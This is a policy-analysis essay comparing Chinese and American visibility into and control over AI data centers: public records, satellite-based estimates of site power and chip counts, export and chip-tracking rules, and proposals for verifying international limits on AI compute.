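Utilities have the best of these records because they meter the electricity, but there are thousands of them and they generally keep customer data confidential. Their queues are much less useful because they include speculative projects. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes new tariffs and other measures to weed these out. In October 2026 the Energy Department called for a way to track continuously whether each project opens, shrinks or gets canceled (Howland,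 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Its main concern was who pays for new power plants, but the tracking would also help anyone counting data centers.

Air permits are usually public and can be very detailed, because regulators need to know the number and size of the engines. They set a rough upper limit on the power a site can generate on-site. But anyone relying on Mississippi's permits would have missed xAI's temporary turbines in Southaven, which had at least 495 megawatts of generating capacity.

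State AI laws are of limited help in locating compute. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to list their data centers or chips. Under such a law, a state might learn that a company has trained a very large model but not where.

The nondisclosure agreements that developers ask local officials to sign make these records harder to combine. An agreement can cover the company's name, the project's size and the terms of a tax deal. The county may then withhold documents from residents as trade secrets until the developer announces the project. The agreements also keep this information from officials in neighboring counties, who may be negotiating with the same developer under another name.

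Such an agreement can't stop a federal agency from getting the information if the agency has the legal power to demand it. But agencies seldom ask, and counties have no duty to pass on what they know. Even a county that hasn't signed an agreement usually knows more about the building than about the servers, although its tax office may have a value for the equipment.

### The reporting rule that never took effect

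The Commerce Department came close to creating an official list of the largest American clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports on clusters with fast links between the chips and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (100 EFLOPS). Reaching that threshold takes about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit. The rule would also have required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

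President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. Companies had to report under the order itself while it was in force, so the department may still have a partial list. Any such list would date from before xAI began work on Colossus 2.

The threshold would have left out thousands of smaller data centers, including some that could do useful AI work together. It would still have covered the five largest American campuses, which had a combined 4.9 million H100e in November 2026. Quarterly reports from a few companies could have given the government a better count of frontier compute than any of its energy surveys will. The rule would also have covered training runs, which China's monitoring system doesn't appear to identify.

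### Compute abroad

A count of data centers inside a country doesn't show how much compute its companies have, because they can also rent it abroad. Chinese companies will rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad in 2026, according to an estimate reported by ServerNews. The official total implies the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s in China itself, so rented foreign compute would be nearly a third of what is available to them. If the domestic figure is really 1.1 million, the foreign share is almost half.

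China's census covered facilities in China, so it left out this compute. Chinese companies own much less compute abroad than they rent. Strider and SCSP found only two Chinese-owned AI data centers outside the country, one already running in Jakarta and one announced for Pasig in the Philippines. Their search ended in March 2025 and relied on Chinese-language descriptions, so it may have missed some. Chinese officials could ask companies about their foreign rentals, but they could not check the answers with energy inspectors or data from the machines.

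American companies also have a great deal of compute abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centers in dozens of countries, and EIA's proposed survey would not cover those sites. For some countries, the Commerce Department has better records of American chips than it has for Ohio or Texas, because chips sold there need an export license. In November 2025 the department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements that don't apply to chips sold within the United States.

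An export license identifies the buyer of the chips, but not necessarily everyone who will rent them. The American government may therefore know that a cloud company in Southeast Asia has 20,000 Nvidia chips without knowing that a Chinese developer uses most of them.

### Location, quantity, user and use

| | China's government | The US government |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Good for registered centers, weaker for private and military ones | Good locally, with no national list |
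| Quantity | Known to within a factor of about two | No official figure |
| User | Knows most operators and some of their customers | Knows some owners and few of their customers |
| Use | Sees how busy many centers are, but probably not the task | Knows very little |

Location is the easiest of the four for both governments to find out. Any large data center needs land and power, so somebody in local government or at a utility knows about it. Chinese provincial governments have to report what they know to Beijing. An American official who wanted a national list would have to assemble it from the records of utilities, counties and state regulators, or buy one from a research company.

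China's advantage in knowing how much compute it has is smaller than its precise totals suggest. The totals could be off by up to a factor of two, and the company returns behind them are secret. Chinese officials with access to those returns may know much more, since the census asked for the number of chips at each site. American officials could make a rough estimate from Nvidia's sales and company accounts, but this would show how many chips the companies bought rather than where they put them.

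The user is harder to identify because many AI companies rent their compute. In China the three state telecom companies run many of the data centers, so the state can find out who their customers are. American cloud companies know who pays them, but have no general duty to tell the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify who their foreign customers are and report when one trains a large model. That rule was also unfinished when Biden left office, and it would not have covered American customers.

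Neither government can learn much from its records about what computing clusters are used for. Pengcheng's workload measurements and electricity data can show whether a cluster is busy, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, a government would need information from the cloud company or the developer, or a technical way to check the chips.

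## What can outsiders see from satellites and public records?

Outside researchers can usually find a very large AI data center in the United States and estimate its electrical capacity to within about 40 percent. They have found far fewer sites in China. In both countries, they usually infer the number of chips from a site's electrical capacity, and they often don't know who uses the chips. Most of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with permits, company statements and news reports.

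### Finding a site

Researchers usually start with a news story or company announcement that gives a rough location, then look through satellite images of that area. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi. In images of Madison County, it found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that resembled an Amazon data center it already knew in Indiana. Researchers sometimes also find sites they weren't looking for. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, Epoch AI came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

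A large, pale building with a flat roof could be a data center or a warehouse, so researchers check what stands around it. An AI data center has cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, and rows of backup generators, which look like plain shipping containers. It also needs a substation, which is usually outdoors in the United States but often inside a building in China. Even then, the cables leading out of it are visible.

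Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of about 10 meters per pixel, which is enough to tell when builders cleared the land and put up the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at 30 centimeters per pixel or better.

Permits can provide details that satellite images don't show. The combined capacity of the backup generators listed in an air permit often matches the site's peak power, though the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, so researchers can learn about a later phase before anyone clears the land.

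### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. It then applies this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

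The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts, so this flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

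The 210 megawatts is the building's cooling capacity, and its IT power is somewhat lower. The ratio of cooling capacity to IT power must be between 1 and the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which Epoch AI assumes is 1.2 for Google, so the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

### From megawatts to chips

Companies occasionally disclose how many chips a site has. Otherwise, Epoch AI works out the number from the power and then converts it to H100-equivalents:

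- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The two overheads cover the rest of the server and the other IT equipment, and together come to about 1.74. The last number is the 8-bit speed of one H100. Huawei's Horinger campus has an estimated peak speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and dividing that by the speed of one H100 gives about 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

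The formulas only work if the researchers know the type of chip, which they can't see. Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which chips the owner was buying a few months before the building opened. For example, Epoch AI assumes that Alibaba's Zhangbei site uses Nvidia's slowed-down H20. If Alibaba had installed Huawei's chips instead, the site could look the same from above but have about 2.5 times as much computing power.

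Some of the racks may also be empty. Cottier and Bye found enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power in four buildings at Horinger, after leaving out a zone with too few cooling towers for AI. Epoch AI's timeline lists 216 megawatts for those four buildings because Epoch applied the surrounding area's reported rack occupancy of 76 percent, though Huawei's own rate could be quite different.

These uncertainties add up. The top of the confidence interval for Horinger's computing power is about four times the bottom.

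### How accurate are the power estimates?

Epoch AI's cooling model gave nearly perfect estimates in the two cases where Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity. In other cases, Epoch AI could only compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's results were 77 to 118 percent of those values. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same data, so the errors for new sites are probably larger. A broader analysis suggests that 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In theory, the cooling model could be off by a factor of two, because the same equipment can remove more or less heat depending on how the owner runs it.

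The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The researchers caught the mistake because the estimate was far too high for a building of that size, but they could easily miss a 30 percent overestimate.

Some designs have little visible cooling. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusual design in China, the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, with a planned 800 megawatts of IT power and no central chillers.

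Researchers can reduce these errors by combining several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on total power. These gave a range of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 147.

Forecasts are less reliable than estimates of what is already built. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American campuses to reach about a gigawatt of total facility power by July 2026. A year later, Meta's Prometheus had 676 megawatts of IT power and Microsoft's Atlanta campus had 636, according to Epoch AI. Even if total facility power were 1.4 times IT power (a PUE of 1.4), both would be short of a gigawatt. Permits show what a company plans to build, but the company can change its schedule without announcing it.

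### Checking companies' claims in Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images can also test companies' claims about their own projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) does this for two sites. A trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and identified the equipment at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis.

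The developer Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a data center in Ajman, and satellite images from that week are consistent with the announcement. On April 21, 2025, it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was still nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company also first said the data center would be running by the third quarter of 2025, then pushed the first phase back to December 2026.

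In Memphis, the analyst estimated a new substation's capacity at 150 megawatts because it was about the same size as another that the local utility had put at 150. The utility's announcement gave the same figure for the new substation. Epoch AI's estimates from the site's cooling equipment were less informative, ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

The most consequential count was of xAI's gas turbines. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, when xAI had been seeking permission for 15. The analyst counted 12 in a satellite image from October 2025, by which time xAI was allowed to run 15 permanent turbines.

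The October count does not prove that xAI had changed its behavior, although the study treats it as proof. xAI was installing turbines across the state line in Southaven that same autumn, and an image of the first Colossus site could not show them. The count of 35 came from a plane that opponents had sent up for the purpose. A satellite could have provided the same evidence, but someone would still have needed a reason to buy an image of that site.

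Two case studies can show that the method works on well-documented sites, but not how often it works. The study lists many limits. Clouds can block the view, a nearby substation may serve someone else, and smaller data centers can sit inside ordinary buildings. It also describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that power use and the type and number of chips are hard to work out from satellite images. Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power capacity, but they still seem right about chips.

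### How much of the world's compute have researchers found?

Epoch AI's database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI. The share had reached 46 percent by early December, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales.

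Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, places only three of the 86 sites in China and attributes the low number to what open sources can verify. By November there were at least four: Horinger, Zhangbei, VNET's campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu. If Wuhu has about as much computing power as Horinger, the four have roughly 320,000 H100e. That is about 15 percent of the official Chinese total for June 2026, or 30 percent if the true total is half the official one.

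Outsiders can learn more about American sites than Chinese ones, mainly because of differences in public records. Many American local governments put permits online, where researchers can search them by company name or address. Some also publish tax agreements, and grid operators announce large new users. For Chinese sites, researchers rely more on satellite images, tenders, and announcements by companies and local officials. The tenders and announcements can be useful, but they're scattered and tend to cover what officials want to publicize.

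A local announcement helped date Building 2 at Horinger. Images from June 2026 showed that the building was structurally complete but still had construction equipment around it, and by mid-August there was little activity. The local government then announced that the building had completed its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23. Epoch AI added three months for installing the servers, which gave an opening date of December 22. The filing is good evidence that the building was finished, but the three months are an assumption. Building 4 on the same campus took much longer to start running after its walls were up.

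China's official plan also makes data centers easier to find because it names the clusters. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* identifies particular developments, such as a digital industrial park in Wuhu. Knowing the city is often enough for a researcher to find the site. Data Center Map's *VNET Ulanqab Super Intelligent Computing Flagship Base*, a commercial directory entry, gives only the city and states that the exact location is not public. Epoch AI has nevertheless tracked a VNET campus in Ulanqab building by building since workers cleared the land.

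### Z.ai's missing gigawatt

A site is much harder to find when nobody has named the city, as with Z.ai's reported one-gigawatt data center. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, Bloomberg's July 2026 report relied on one unnamed person, who said the site was finished and partly switched on but did not disclose its location, cost, construction timeline or chip supplier.

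A finished gigawatt site should be easy to spot. At a PUE of 1.4, it would have about 710 megawatts of IT power, more than three times as much as VNET's Ulanqab campus. It would need at least 24 cooling towers as large as Google's in Omaha, or other equipment with the same cooling capacity. Yet Cottier and Bye, who published their search of the major Chinese hubs four months after the Bloomberg report, found no Z.ai site likely to match Horinger's computing power.

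This and the report could both be right if the site is outside the hubs, if the gigawatt is spread over several places, or if the site is in a hub but holds too few chips to rank near Horinger. The source said Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. At Horinger's ratio, 10,000 chips need about 15 megawatts, so it would take nearly 50 clusters of that size to use all the power at a gigawatt site. This is another reason to think the gigawatt is the power available rather than the power the installed computers use.

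Z.ai also had little reason to correct an exaggeration, because its shares rose 37 percent amid the reports (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*).

A single set of high-resolution satellite images covering all of China would cost more than $140 million, based on the Federation of American Scientists' lowest price of about $15 per square kilometer. Researchers could look for cleared land in free images first, but they would find a great many construction sites. A tender or local news story that named the county would help far more.

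### Who uses the chips, and for what?

Finding a site doesn't reveal who uses it. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as both chip owner and user at VNET's Ulanqab campus, but marks both entries as "speculative". Even after touring Galaxy in September 2026, Tan and colleagues identify its tenants only as "two internet giants". The users of American sites can be just as hard to identify, since a cloud company may divide one building among several customers.

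Images are a little better at showing whether a building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for water vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and colored ghosts around the fans. Spinning blades produce these ghosts because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. At Zhangbei, snow in some of the fan openings suggested that those chillers were off, because warm air would have melted it.

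None of these signs shows how heavily the chips are used. AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, but an individual site could be well outside that range. Heat-sensing satellites may help. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 meters, enough to compare the heat from different buildings.

Even with a precise heat measurement, outsiders could learn little about what a cluster is being used for. Huawei designed the servers at Horinger for both training and inference, and a cluster can give off as much heat running an existing model for customers as training a new one.

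## What control over AI does siting give each government?

Both governments can use siting to limit how much AI compute a company builds, but siting gives them little control over what the company does with that compute. China's government has more ways to stop a new data center. The American government has more control over the chips, because American companies design most of the best ones, but it uses that control almost entirely on exported chips.

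### The case for compute governance

A government that wants to regulate AI could try to control the data, the algorithms, the finished models or the computing that produces them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for controlling the computing, an approach known as compute governance. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much power. Governments can count chips and keep people from getting them, but restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. A few companies also dominate the key steps in making advanced chips.

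Only part of a government's control over AI compute depends on siting. A gigawatt campus is easy to notice, but the same chips spread across a hundred ordinary buildings might not be. A site's power supply gives only a rough idea of how many chips it holds, so counting them depends more on information about the chips themselves. A government can deny a company compute by refusing it a site or by blocking chip sales, but refusing a site is usually weaker because the company can try somewhere else. Governments can also gain control because few companies make advanced chips, which has nothing to do with where data centers are built.

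*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. The paper is about international agreements, but the same reasoning applies to domestic rules.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists four kinds of duty governments could impose on AI companies: giving notice of very large training runs, reporting on security, reporting large data centers and foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. An authority that approves sites could easily collect the data-center reports and check physical security, but it would have no obvious way to learn about training runs or safety tests.

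The usual threshold for a very large training run is 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 would reach it in about a day and a cluster of 10,000 H100e in about five months. The smaller cluster would need only about 21 megawatts of IT power, even at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus. Rules that cover only gigawatt campuses would therefore miss some sites that can cross the threshold.

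### Who controls what

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Site approval | Provincial energy quotas, and national approval for large projects | Local zoning and state permits, with little federal say on private land |
| Power supply | State grid companies | Utilities, mostly under state regulators |
| Public money | Government bonds, state funds and state telecom companies | State tax relief, and some federal loans and grants |
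| Chip choice | Chinese chips only, in centers with government support | Export controls, but few limits on sales at home |
| Cloud access | State telecom companies run many of the centers | A license to serve Chinese companies abroad, but no general duty to identify customers |

### What are China's hub rules for?

The hub program's stated aims are industrial and regional. Planners wanted to relieve the crowded east, develop the west and use its renewable power, and they later added stricter efficiency rules. The draft 2 trillion yuan plan has similar aims. Virata reports that it is meant to speed up the use of AI across the economy and advance quantum computing and humanoid robots.

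No published hub rule appears to cover AI safety, meaning what a model can do or how its developer tests it. The cyberspace regulator receives the hub plans, presumably to check data and network security. A company can pass the energy review for a very large cluster without telling anyone what it will train there.

China regulates AI models separately. Since August 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before releasing a generative AI service to the public, and the service's content must be consistent with "core socialist values", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Services that can influence public opinion must also file their algorithms with the cyberspace regulator. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires risk monitoring and safety assessments for AI. A comprehensive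 AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023 but has not passed.

These rules mostly apply to a service and its provider, whether the servers are in Ulanqab or Shanghai. The government could link these rules to siting by requiring a safety plan for the models before it grants national approval for a large data center. That would be a small administrative step, but there is no public sign that officials are planning it.

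### Chinese chips in Chinese data centers

China's government interferes more with the choice of chips than with anything else inside a data center. Centers with government support must already use Chinese chips, and Constantin reports that the draft plan would reserve at least 80 percent of the new network's technology for Chinese suppliers.

The chip rules also serve industrial policy, but they affect how AI is governed. Each Chinese chip that replaces an American one reduces Washington's influence over Chinese AI. The switch to Chinese chips also gives Beijing a concentrated domestic supply chain, since Huawei makes so many of them.

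State purchases could take up much of that supply. At American construction costs and Horinger's efficiency, 2 trillion yuan would buy about 3.7 million H100e. If Chinese chips provided 80 percent of that over five years, the network would need about 590,000 H100e of them a year, or two-thirds of Huawei's expected output in 2026. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, also thinks limited chip production could hinder the plan. If the state bought that many chips, private developers would have to compete for the rest or rent from the state telecom companies. That would give the government more influence over who trains large models than any rule about location would.

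### What can American governments attach conditions to?

The federal government has the most freedom to set conditions on its own land, where it can write them into a lease. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to require companies building AI data centers on federal sites to meet security standards and assess how their models could affect national security. President Trump revoked that requirement in July 2025, in an order that also sped up permits. The Energy Department could still put security or reporting terms into individual leases, but a company that disliked them could build on private land.

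Washington can also act against foreign owners. In 2024 it shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, according to Shah and Feldman's *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026). Shah and Feldman worry more about shared buildings, where an American company may train a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant, and a technician could plant a device or swap a component. They propose baseline standards for data centers with sensitive AI projects, covering building access, staff screening and hardware checks.

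No such standards apply across the industry. A January 2025 rule would have set safeguards for data centers that store model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the Trump administration never enforced it and withdrew most of it in November 2026. The Commerce Department also drafted limits on Chinese equipment in American data centers, then shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing.

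The main state AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act (in force from January 2027), regulate developers rather than data centers. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to avoid them by building in Mississippi. But neither law gives the state a reason to inspect a data center.

Some members of Congress want to use siting much more directly to control AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers, and in November 2026 Senator Josh Hawley urged fellow Republicans to act on a moratorium before they lose their Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He has also cosponsored a bill that would make data centers disclose their current and future utility use. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create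 Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department.

A national moratorium on new data centers would be a crude way to make AI safer. It would block a hospital's data center as well as a frontier training cluster, while the chips already installed at the largest campuses would keep running. Some companies would build abroad. But it would at least slow the growth of American compute, which no existing siting rule is designed to do.

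### Chips abroad

Washington's strongest controls apply outside the United States. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips in other countries, even when they couldn't buy them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to supply chips for a data center that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license.

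The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the rule applies from about 760 H100s. The reporting rule that the department proposed for American clusters in 2024 would have applied from about 50,000 H100s. The new rule also counts chips across linked data centers, so a cloud company can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between buildings.

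If the rule works, Chinese companies could lose much of the roughly 1 million H100e they rent abroad. They would have less compute overall, and a larger share of it would be in China, where Beijing but not Washington can inspect it. But the rule applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer, which gives customers a reason to conceal their identity by renting through intermediaries.

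Chips are also smuggled into China, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3 (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Congress's main response is the Chip Security Act. The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options for this mechanism as inspections, statements by the company, or signals from the chip.

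In the last option, trusted servers measure how quickly a chip replies. Given the speed of light in fiber, a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 100 kilometers away. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not to identify a building. The method also depends on the chip's cryptographic key staying secret, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the replies.

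The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia's later actions support his account. On November 30 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to use its tracking software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

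A more serious weakness is that the Commerce Department could choose inspections alone. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so owners could move chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection follows from the bill's wording.

As of December 4, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. The March version covers only chips that go abroad, so Washington could not use it to find out how many are in Texas.

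### Does central planning make AI easier to govern?

The best argument that siting gives China's government control over AI is that it already has the means to enforce rules on new clusters. If Beijing decided that no new cluster above a certain size could open without a safety review, it could add the review to the national approval process. State grid companies could refuse to connect projects that failed, and officials could use the register of computing centers to find clusters that had skipped the review. Washington would probably need a new law to require such a review, and companies or states might challenge that law in court.

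Local interests sometimes override central rules, however. Several provinces reportedly still offer AI centers cheap electricity despite the 2024 action plan, and much state money went to Xinjiang, outside the hubs. A local government that wants a data center would have the same reasons to overlook a safety rule, and a breach would be harder to notice than an electricity discount.

The Chinese state also both builds and regulates data centers. The NDRC helps decide which large projects may go ahead, and state telecom companies build many of them. If one of those companies broke a safety rule, the government would have to halt its own investment. American states can have a similar conflict, as Mississippi did when it courted xAI while regulating the company's turbines.

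Outsiders could challenge Mississippi's reading of the law. Opponents sued xAI, and a federal judge rejected that reading. In China, by contrast, the census returns are secret, and CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* reports that companies face much less local opposition. That helps them build, but it also means fewer people are looking for violations. The American checks have limits too, since the lawsuit is about air pollution and does not affect what xAI trains.

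Central planning probably makes it easier for Beijing to stop a large project. But it doesn't give Beijing a reason to do so for AI safety, and it leaves outsiders with little way to check whether a safety rule is working.

### Are a few hyperscalers easier to regulate than thousands of Chinese centers?

The number of Chinese centers in this comparison is too high. China had just over 500 AI data centers operating in June 2026, and a few companies, such as Alibaba, run many of the important ones. The United States may well have more sites, since the EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year to its proposed survey, though it covers data centers of all kinds.

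American compute is still very concentrated. The five largest campuses have more than twice the computing power that China officially reports for the whole country, so a rule that applied only to their operators would cover a great deal of frontier compute. These companies also have the staff and records to comply. A center with a thousand little-known chips in a poor Chinese city may have neither, though it matters much less.

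Regulating the operators would not automatically reveal who uses the chips, because cloud companies rent to many customers. Shah and Feldman estimate that buildings with several tenants hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Governments would need the cloud companies to identify their customers, which is easier to require when there are only a few companies.

Large companies can also resist regulation more effectively. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip bill from the defense package, and Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million on the effort. So far, the main obstacle to regulating American compute has been political. The unfinished federal rules on reporting large clusters and identifying foreign cloud customers would both have been practical with so few companies involved.

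## What would each system mean for verifying an international agreement?

No international agreement limits AI compute or requires countries to declare it, but researchers have proposed several such agreements. How China and the United States build and record their data centers would affect how well each could prove it was complying.

So far the two governments have mainly agreed to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Xi and President Trump also agreed that humans should stay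 in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Britain wants a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to control AI and notice when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None mentions chips or data centers. The independent checks are the closest to verifying compute, but checking how a company manages risks is much easier than proving that a country has no undeclared cluster.

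### Five steps

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI compute combine the same steps:

1. Each country declares its AI chips and where they are.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with manufacturers' production and sales records.
3. Governments look for sites that the declaration left out.
4. Inspectors visit the declared sites, and any suspicious ones, to count the chips and make sure none leave unnoticed.
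5. Inspectors check what the chips are doing.

Suppose a country declares 1 million chips and sales records show 1.05 million. The missing 50,000 could be broken, resold abroad, stored in a warehouse or running in an undeclared data center. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) tries to rule out the innocent explanations by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and by requiring 14 days' notice before a country moves any chips.

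The fifth step is the hardest, because the same chips can train a prohibited model or answer customers' questions. Under one approach that Scher and Thiergart describe, the owner would have to account for the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the owner can't explain 3 percent of them, that time is enough for about 6 × 10²³ operations at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. That is more than half of what the draft treaty would allow for a single training run, so the accounts would have to be very accurate.

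Inspectors would also need to check that the explanations were true, for example by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs. They would have to rerun them in a data center that both countries trusted not to leak the code or data, and building one could take years.

### What the main proposals would do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail. Security features built into chips would record what the chips do, devices on the network would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

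Governments could start whistleblower programs and interviews fairly quickly. The three technical layers need much more research, and until that is done, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around them. The scheme targets projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would not affect most universities and small companies.

Scher and Thiergart survey a wider range of methods and put more weight on physical access. With existing technology, inspectors could count a random sample of the chips at each declared site and leave cameras behind. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips that could reliably report their own location were at least two years away. Nvidia now has tracking software, but it is designed to catch smugglers, and a government with the chips in its own buildings would be a much tougher opponent.

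The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes furthest. The institute's researchers want to halt work on superintelligence because they think it could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days.

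Owners would have to keep these clusters in monitored facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters would move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the treaty would cover many research labs and start-ups. The proposed timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, so a country could miss the 120-day deadline without trying to cheat.

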